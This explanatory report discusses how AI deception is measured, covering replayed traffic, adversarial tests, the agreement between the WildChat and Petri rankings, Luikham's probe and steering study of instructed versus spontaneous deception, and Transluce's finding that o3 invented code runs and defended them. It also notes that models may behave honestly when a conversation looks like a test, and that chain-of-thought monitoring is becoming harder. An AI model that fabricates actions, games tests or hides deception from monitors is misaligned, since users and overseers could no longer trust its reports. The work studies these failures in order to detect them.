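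The rise on the coding test is harder to interpret. In some tasks, the request did not match the code the model was given, and GPT-5.2 tended to write the entire missing program from scratch. OpenAI calls this arguably benign because the model made a real attempt and did not falsely claim success. If so, some of the rise does not reflect more dishonesty.

The table also shows that a collection of past failures can be a poor guide to new ones. Requests like those that had led to deception before were only about 1.5 times as likely as ordinary requests to lead GPT-5.1 to deceive. This is probably because GPT-5.1's main form of deception, calculator hacking, happened on everyday questions. The ratio was 3.4 for GPT-5.2, which did much less calculator hacking.

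The two kinds of evidence sometimes agree about successive models. GPT-6 Astra was less deceptive than GPT-5.6 Sol in replayed coding work and on the coding-deception and broken-search tests. OpenAI also reports that Astra responded more safely to difficult requests from real use and from red-teamers, people who deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

### Rankings from WildChat and Petri

The agreement is much closer when the comparison covers many models. Sheahan and Carroll collected replies from each of 15 models to 10,000 WildChat prompts and had GPT-5.4 flag any reply containing something it judged misaligned. They gave it no list of categories, so the share of flagged replies measures bad behaviour in general, not just dishonesty.

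They compared the resulting order with published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for automated audits. Petri generates artificial multi-turn conversations to draw out high-stakes misbehaviour, such as deceiving people, undermining oversight or resisting shutdown. Eleven models had scores from both methods. The rank correlation was 0.973, where 1 would mean an identical order, and the two methods ordered 53 of the 55 possible pairs the same way. Unless there were ties, these figures imply that moving one model two places would make the rankings identical.

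Sheahan and Carroll took the Petri scores from a chart and inferred some of the models' names from their release dates, so a few of the names could be wrong. Random mislabelling would more likely weaken the agreement than create it.

The researchers offer two explanations for the match and do not know which is right. Ordinary chats may reveal a general safety trait, so that a model that behaves well in them is also less likely to deceive its overseers when the stakes are high. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may depend largely on common failures that can appear in any scenario, such as hallucinating, handling uncertainty badly or complying too readily.

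If a general safety trait explains the match, an easily collected sample of chats could partly substitute for a high-stakes audit. If common failures in both scores explain it, the match is no evidence that ordinary chats can predict high-stakes deception, and Petri's overall score is weaker evidence about such deception than its scenarios suggest. The second explanation seems more likely because it doesn't require short, often trivial chats to reveal how a model would treat its overseers. Researchers could test it by ranking the models on only the most serious failures that Petri finds. If the match with WildChat disappears, common failures were probably responsible for it.

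Release dates may also explain part of the match between the two rankings. Both methods show a similar trend over time, and if newer models generally do better on both, the rankings will largely agree even if neither method can distinguish between two models released in the same month.

The grader is another possible source of error, since GPT-5.4 may have scored other OpenAI models too leniently. The match with Petri is some reassurance, because Petri comes from a competitor and there is no obvious reason it would favour OpenAI. A smaller bias could still have changed the scores without changing the order.

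The near-perfect match does not contradict the GPT-5.2 results. Models from several companies and generations can differ so much in overall behaviour that almost any broad test will rank them in a similar order. Two successive models from one company are usually more alike. The newer one may have fewer failures of some kinds and more of others, so the rate of one specific failure can easily move in the opposite direction from the total.

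### Instructed and spontaneous deception inside a model

Adversarial prompts would be more informative about ordinary use if the lies they produce involved the same internal activity as lies that nobody asked for. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) looked for this overlap in Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Each system prompt described a situation and gave the model a fact, which the user then asked about. In the instructed version, the system prompt also told the model to be honest, to fabricate or to leave something out. The spontaneous version had no such instruction, but the situation gave the model an incentive to deceive.

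Luikham trained probes on the model's internal activity to detect each kind of deception, then tested them on both. Some probes only had to separate honest replies from deceptive ones, and their score is the average of their accuracy on the two. Others also had to distinguish fabrication from omission.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | Honest or deceptive | Fabrications identified | Omissions identified |
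|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 98.0% | 100% | 92.0% |
| Instructed | Instructed | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 89.3% | 16.4% | 39.3% |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 93.4% | 92.5% | 77.1% |

Probes trained on spontaneous deception worked almost perfectly on instructed deception. Probes trained on instructed deception transferred less well, but the loss was small when the task was only to tell honest replies from deceptive ones. On spontaneous replies, a probe trained on instructed deception scored 89.3%, compared with 93.4% for one trained on spontaneous deception. The 89.3% may be slightly too high, because it is the best result from several ways of choosing which part of the text to train on.

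The transfer failed when the probe also had to identify the type of deception. After training on instructed examples, it recognised only about one in six spontaneous fabrications. A developer who used such a probe to count fabrications in real traffic could greatly underestimate their rate, even though the probe made no mistakes on instructed examples.

Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces than instructed deception, so a probe that has learned to find them can easily detect the instructed kind. A grader labeled which spontaneous replies were deceptive, and its mistakes may also have kept the probe from relying on peculiarities of one setting.

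Luikham also altered the model's activity while it was answering, and the instructed examples were generally more useful for this. On the spontaneous prompts meant to draw out fabrication, the model's average fabrication score was 6 out of 100. Pushing its activity in the direction from instructed fabrication raised the score to 85, while the direction from spontaneous fabrication raised it to 46. Luikham took these directions from the model's activity at the end of the prompt, where the instructed and spontaneous ones had little in common. Their cosine similarity for fabrication was only about 0.05, where 1 means identical and unrelated directions would be close to 0. Directions taken from the replies overlapped considerably, with a similarity of about 0.5 for fabrication.

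Instructed and spontaneous deception therefore seem to involve some of the same internal activity, at least in this one model from 2024. But "spontaneous" means only that nobody told the model to deceive. Another model wrote the situations, and they still rewarded deception, so they are pressure prompts rather than ordinary requests. The study doesn't show whether the same activity occurs when a model invents a reference in a reply to a student, with no apparent reason to mislead anyone.

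### Looking for invented actions with unremarkable requests

An evaluator can also search for a specific kind of dishonesty without pressuring the model. Transluce tested a pre-release version of o3 this way in 2025. Its researchers conducted some of the conversations, and another AI model conducted others. Both asked for everyday technical help and followed up on o3's replies. Although o3 had no tool for running code in these conversations, it often claimed to have run some.

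In one case, a user asked o3 for a random prime number, a request that gave it no reason to lie. o3 gave one and claimed to have checked it with a program. When the user pointed out that the number was not prime, o3 blamed a copying error and still claimed that it had run the program.

A typical adversarial honesty test would probably have missed o3's false claims to have run code, because such tests check for lies in situations where the model has an incentive to lie. A random sample of chats might have contained one of these claims, but a grader reading a single reply could easily have believed it. Transluce knew that o3 could not run code, so it could recognise every such claim as false, and its follow-up questions showed how o3 defended them.

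The investigation does not show how often o3 invented actions in ordinary use, because the evaluators chose requests that invited claims about running code and followed up on suspicious answers. It also does not prove that o3 was knowingly lying. Transluce pointed out that the model could not see its reasoning from earlier turns, so it may have produced a plausible account when a user asked how it had reached an answer.

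OpenAI's tests with missing images and broken browsers have a similar design, with an ordinary request made in unusual circumstances. They work well for finding quiet fabrications before a release. A replay or a random sample can then measure how common each newly discovered kind of fabrication is.

### What ordinary traffic cannot show

Some failures are too rare to appear reliably in any practical sample of ordinary requests. OpenAI says its replay experiments cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. By the rule of three, an evaluator would need to replay about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in ten million replies. OpenAI therefore describes replays as a complement to adversarial tests and red-teaming, and considers targeted tests better for rare but severe risks.

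Past traffic also lacks requests that depend on abilities only the new model has. Checking suspicious replies more often does not help because, as Williams and colleagues point out, such methods still depend on old conversations to bring out the failure. The evaluator has to write new tasks that use the new abilities.

Strategic deception is the hardest failure to find in ordinary traffic, because the model behaves honestly until a lie would serve some aim and is unlikely to be discovered. An adversarial test can create such an opportunity when the sampled conversations contain none, but the model also has good reason to behave honestly when a conversation looks like a test.

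If the model took such an opportunity in real use, the evidence might appear only in its chain of thought. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, so that evidence is becoming less dependable.
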